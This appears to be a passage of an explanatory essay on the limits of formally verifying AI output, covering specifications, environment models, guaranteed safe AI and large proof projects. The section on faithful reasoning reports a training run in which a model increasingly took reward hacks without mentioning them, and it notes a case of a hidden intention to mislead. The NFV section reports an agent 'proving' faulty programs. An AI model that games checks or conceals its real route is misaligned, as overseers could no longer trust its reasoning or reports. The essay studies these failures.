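Either answer can also be "undefined", for example if the model doesn't follow the instructions, so there are nine possible values. The judge could neither verify nor refute the claim that America was discovered in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered it. The system stores each value so that a statement doesn't change from true to false halfway through a proof.

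The program inferred 712 facts from the 228 stated in the medical knowledge base. It found 92 gluts that correspond to medically significant errors, including the ones about opioids and beta-blockers. The contradictions didn't spread, so the program could still reason about other drugs. On two sets of factual questions, asking about verification and refutation separately improved the F1 score by about six percentage points. Some of that gain may come from skipping the hardest questions, because the system abstained on uncertain and inconsistent cases.

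Allen and colleagues prove that the logic remains sound when a language model supplies the truth values, and that it remains complete, meaning the program can derive everything that follows.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the model's answers are true. If the judge verifies the false claim "beta-blockers are safe in asthma" and fails to refute it, the program receives the value "true", no glut appears, and every later step is sound. Storing the answer keeps the proof consistent but preserves the mistake. Even when a glut does appear, the logic only limits the damage, and someone still has to find out whether the knowledge base or the language model is wrong.

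### Incomplete specifications

Suppose a shop's only rule about amounts is that a refund may not exceed the price the customer paid. An agent refunds $40 on a $40 order, then refunds another $40 on the same order. A verifier can prove that each refund obeys the rule. The shop also needed a rule limiting the total refunded for each order, but had not written one.

Real specifications sometimes require very little. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, collected small Python programs, each with a specification that GPT-4 had written from a description of the task. For 13 of the 116 tasks that passed a first round of filtering, the specification required only that the output have the right type. A sorting function that always returned an empty list would satisfy "the output is a list". Lahiri dropped these tasks because a proof that a program met such a specification would have been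 nearly worthless.

Testing a specification on programs known to be faulty can reveal such gaps. The benchmark from which Lahiri took the tasks measures a specification's completeness as the share of faulty programs it catches. A company could test a written policy the same way, by inventing bad answers and checking that the rules exclude them. But these tests can reveal only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to include.

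Specifications matter more as proofs become easier to produce. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had the model Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the code of a software toolkit. A couple of short prompts led to 16 bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but argue that it doesn't yet show that the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own formal model of the code and its specification. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have some interest in this conclusion, but it's still right, because an AI model that writes both the specification and the proof can leave the same requirement out of both.

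### A wrong model of the environment

A program's behaviour depends on the computer, the software libraries it uses and the inputs people give it. A proof has to describe all of these, and the description may be wrong. Lahiri gives a two-line program that adds 1 to every number in a list and takes the average. Its specification is that the result equals the original list's average plus 1. Lahiri translates both the program and the specification into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, which proves that the program meets the specification.

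The proof treats numbers as exact, so Lahiri restricts the inputs to exact fractions. Python's usual decimal numbers are rounded, which can make the program return a wrong answer. For example, the average of the list [10¹⁶, −10¹⁶] is 0, so the program should return 1. But Python's decimal numbers are 2 apart at that size, so adding 1 to either number in the list and rounding leaves it unchanged. The program therefore returns 0, even though the proof is valid for exact numbers.

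Assumptions about inputs, called preconditions, are another source of error. Suppose a faulty version of the program adds 1 to the total instead of to each number. It returns ½ instead of 1 for the list [0, 0], but it is correct for any list with a single number. If a translator wrongly assumed that lists always have one element, Dafny would prove the faulty program correct. If the translator forgot to require that the list not be empty, Dafny could reject a correct program, since averaging an empty list would require dividing by zero.

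In Lahiri's system, NFV, an AI agent infers the preconditions and translates the program, then searches for a proof that the program meets or violates its specification. NFV keeps the translation separate from the proof and includes safeguards against changing the task midway. The test set had 103 correct programs and 103 faulty ones.

| Method | Programs with a verdict (of 206) | Share of verdicts that were right |
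|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 206 | 72% |
| Agent with a formal verifier but no separate stages | It "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the faulty ones | 50% |
| NFV | 128 | 92% |

The middle row is alarming because the agent produced proofs for almost every faulty program, even though its verifier was sound. Those programs break their specifications, so the agent must have proved something about a different program, specification or set of conditions. A developer who saw only the word "verified" would have learned almost nothing about whether a program was correct, because the agent returned it for nearly every program.

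NFV was far better, but about ten of its 128 verdicts were wrong, and Lahiri traces most of the errors to incorrect preconditions. The programs were short, with a median of seven lines. Larger programs use more libraries and make more assumptions about their environments, which makes those environments harder to describe. A robot's environment is even harder to describe, which is why SafeInferCom's guarantee for plans assumes a fully observable and predictable world.

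### Reasoning that isn't the model's own route

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and writes that the applicant's income is below the minimum in the bank's policy. A verifier confirms the income, the minimum and the conclusion, so the refusal is justified. But the model may have based its decision on the applicant's postcode and found a reason afterwards. If so, the bank can't use the written reason to predict what the model will do with the next applicant.

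Written reasoning is called faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. A valid proof establishes a theorem even if it is unfaithful, for example because the model guessed the result first and wrote the proof afterwards. But faithfulness matters when people use the reasoning as evidence about the model itself, such as when they decide whether it can safely work without supervision.

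*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a model's written reasoning became less informative during training. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to score well without doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to write a program might write one that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers.

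The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. The training run was small and not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

- language about shortcuts in the written reasoning fell by 61%;
- features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts rose by 26%;
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

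Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have concluded the penalty was working. If shortcuts increased in proportion to those features, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

The penalty probably caused the change. In a comparison run, Google hid the written reasoning from the process that applied the pressure, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is one small run, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other models. The effect can reasonably be expected elsewhere, though, because a penalty on what a model writes rewards the model for leaving things out, whether or not its behaviour changes. Google doesn't penalise the content of its models' reasoning, and it cites this run as an example of why.

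Training a model to write chains that pass a step checker could teach it to write a passing argument while getting its answer another way. The experiments with VeriCoT carry this risk too, even though they rewarded valid chains rather than punishing the mention of a shortcut.

Other evidence is mixed. Commenting on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, akulakov describes a case where a tool that reads the model's internal activity found an intention to mislead that was missing from the written reasoning. But METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports work by Google DeepMind in which written reasoning was more faithful when the model needed it to complete the task. A long calculation that the model couldn't have done without writing it out is therefore a more trustworthy record of how it reached its answer than a short explanation attached to an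 easy answer.

### Guaranteed safe AI

If a proof depends on a specification and a model of the environment, one response is to build both with great care and require AI systems to come with proofs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts:

- a **world model**, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it;
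- a **safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The proof may concern a probability. Take an AI system that controls an electricity grid. The world model would describe demand, power stations, cables and the ways in which they fail. The specification might limit the chance of a blackout in any year to one in a million. The verifier would then have to prove

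*P*(blackout within a year, given the system's decisions and the world model) ≤ 0.000001

This is a much stronger claim than "no blackout occurred in testing". It also puts the assumptions in one place, where engineers can inspect and debate them.

Critics object mainly to the world model. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and that descriptions of the physical world are only approximations. For the threats people worry about most, such as an AI system helping to design a dangerous virus, a useful model would have to predict what a new molecule does in human bodies and in a population, and no such model exists. Even a good model needs accurate starting conditions, and someone would have to keep inspecting the hardware to make sure the real system still matched the one in the proof.

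A valid proof also doesn't show that the specification covers everything that matters. "The voltage stays within these limits" is easy to formalise, but "the system doesn't harm anyone" is not, because "harm" is vague. If the system is capable, leaving something out of the specification could lead to very great harm.

Supporters of the approach reply that the world model can use cautious estimates instead of exact values. An engineer who doesn't know how fast a cable heats up can give a range, and the proof then has to work for every value in the range. The system can also compare the model's predictions with measurements while it runs and switch to a simple backup controller when they don't match. And if the AI system can't act outside a narrow task, the proof can cover just that task, so nobody has to model the whole world.

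These replies are good for electricity grids and factory machines, where engineers already have tested models and know the range of conditions, but weaker for an assistant that talks to millions of people. A cautious model of how people respond to advice would have to allow for almost any reaction, so the verifier could prove very little. Switching to a backup also helps only if the mismatch shows up before the damage is done.

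The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funding body, took up the approach in 2024 with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme designed by Dalrymple. The plan was to use advanced AI to help people write world models and specifications, and then to build "gatekeepers" that let a system act in a critical area only with a proof that it meets the specifications.

### Software and mathematics

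The best results so far come from areas where the world model is small or unnecessary. The table compares an answer about a refund with two large verification projects from October 2026.

| | Answer about a refund | Proof that a library doesn't crash | Classification of finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises that could be false | The customer's account of events; the shop's records | The description of the processor and operating system | The axioms of mathematics |
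| What the specification could omit | An exception or limit that nobody wrote down | Whether the output is right | A condition in a definition |
| What the formulas have to match | A policy in English and events in the world | The machine on which people run the library | What mathematicians mean by the terms |

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which tests software by fuzzing, or feeding it huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library.

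Claude turned these tests into formal specifications and proved them in the proof assistant Rocq. A test that passes shows that the inputs somebody tried didn't cause a crash. The proof covers every input up to a limit:

for every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally in the modelled machine

Such a proof rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers put into their own code). Memory errors cause many serious security flaws, so ruling them out is valuable even if the proof shows nothing else.

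The scale of these proofs is new. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts them at about 180 million lines. That is too much for anyone to read, but no one has to, because Rocq's core checks the proofs. The work also found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a region of memory.

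This is a favourable case for several reasons. The program is already formal, so there is no English policy to misread. "Doesn't crash" means almost the same thing for every library. The proofs are about the compiled instructions that the processor executes, so they don't depend on the compiler having translated the source code correctly.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the no-crash guarantees apply only to 239 entry points, to inputs under 64 MB, and to a modelled RISC-V processor running a modelled version of Linux. A library has many functions that no fuzz test calls, and a program can call the same function in ways that the test doesn't. Most laptops and phones use other processors, for which the compiler produces different instructions, so the proofs don't directly apply to them. An error in the model of Linux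 could invalidate a proof even on a RISC-V machine.

A normal exit also doesn't guarantee a correct result. A library for reading documents could return an empty page for every file and still satisfy the specification. Ruling that out requires a separate specification of the correct output for each library. OpenNET reports that, in the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, conforms to the published standard for the format. Standards that precise exist for some software, but most programs have only documentation in English.

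### The enormous theorem

A mathematical proof, such as the one that classifies the finite simple groups, doesn't require a model of a processor or a customer. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, in which any two combine to give another in the collection and each can be undone. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification is a complete list of them. The original proof that the list is complete takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

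*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom called 34 departures from the published record noteworthy.

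The most substantial problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification of finite simple groups. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for the theorem and prove it a different way. As Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, the theorem is true even though its published proof was wrong. This illustrates why a failed check is weak evidence against a conclusion. It is also sobering for human review, since mathematicians had relied on the classification for decades.

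As in the translation of the logic textbook, a wrong definition can get past Lean. A group with more than one element is simple if its only normal subgroups are the one-element group and the group itself. (A normal subgroup is a group inside it, possibly the whole group, that mathematicians can use to break it down.) If someone left out "and the group itself", no group would count as simple, because every group is a normal subgroup of itself. "Every finite simple group is on the list" would then be true because there would be no such groups, and Lean would accept a proof a few lines long.

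An expert would notice that mistake at once. The list is harder to review because it includes sixteen infinite families of groups with elaborate definitions. If one of those definitions accidentally admitted too many groups, the theorem would be weaker than the real classification, and Lean would again accept the proof.

People need to read only the final statement and every definition on which its meaning depends, not all 43.1 million lines. A badly stated lemma in the middle of the proof can't make the final theorem false, because Lean checks that each later step follows from what the lemma actually states. But anyone using that lemma elsewhere has to check its statement too.

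People already need to check whether formal statements match their prose versions. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of AI-generated mathematics, with many results stated in both prose and Lean. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are impressed by the mathematics, but they report in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that many of these pairs diverge, some subtly and some significantly, and that OpenAI has retracted some results. When the two versions differ, a correct Lean proof establishes only the formal one, so a reader who relies on it to cite the prose version may be citing something that nobody has proved.

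Avigad and colleagues, who are experts in formalization, also want people to be able to use the formal libraries. They expect Claude's 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem to get little further use, because mathematicians already knew the theorem was true and the code does little to help them understand it. Computer checking mattered more for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They find the prose proof mostly incomprehensible, but because of the Lean version they have little doubt that the result is correct. When readers can't follow the argument, their confidence depends on the formal statement, so that is the part they most need to read.
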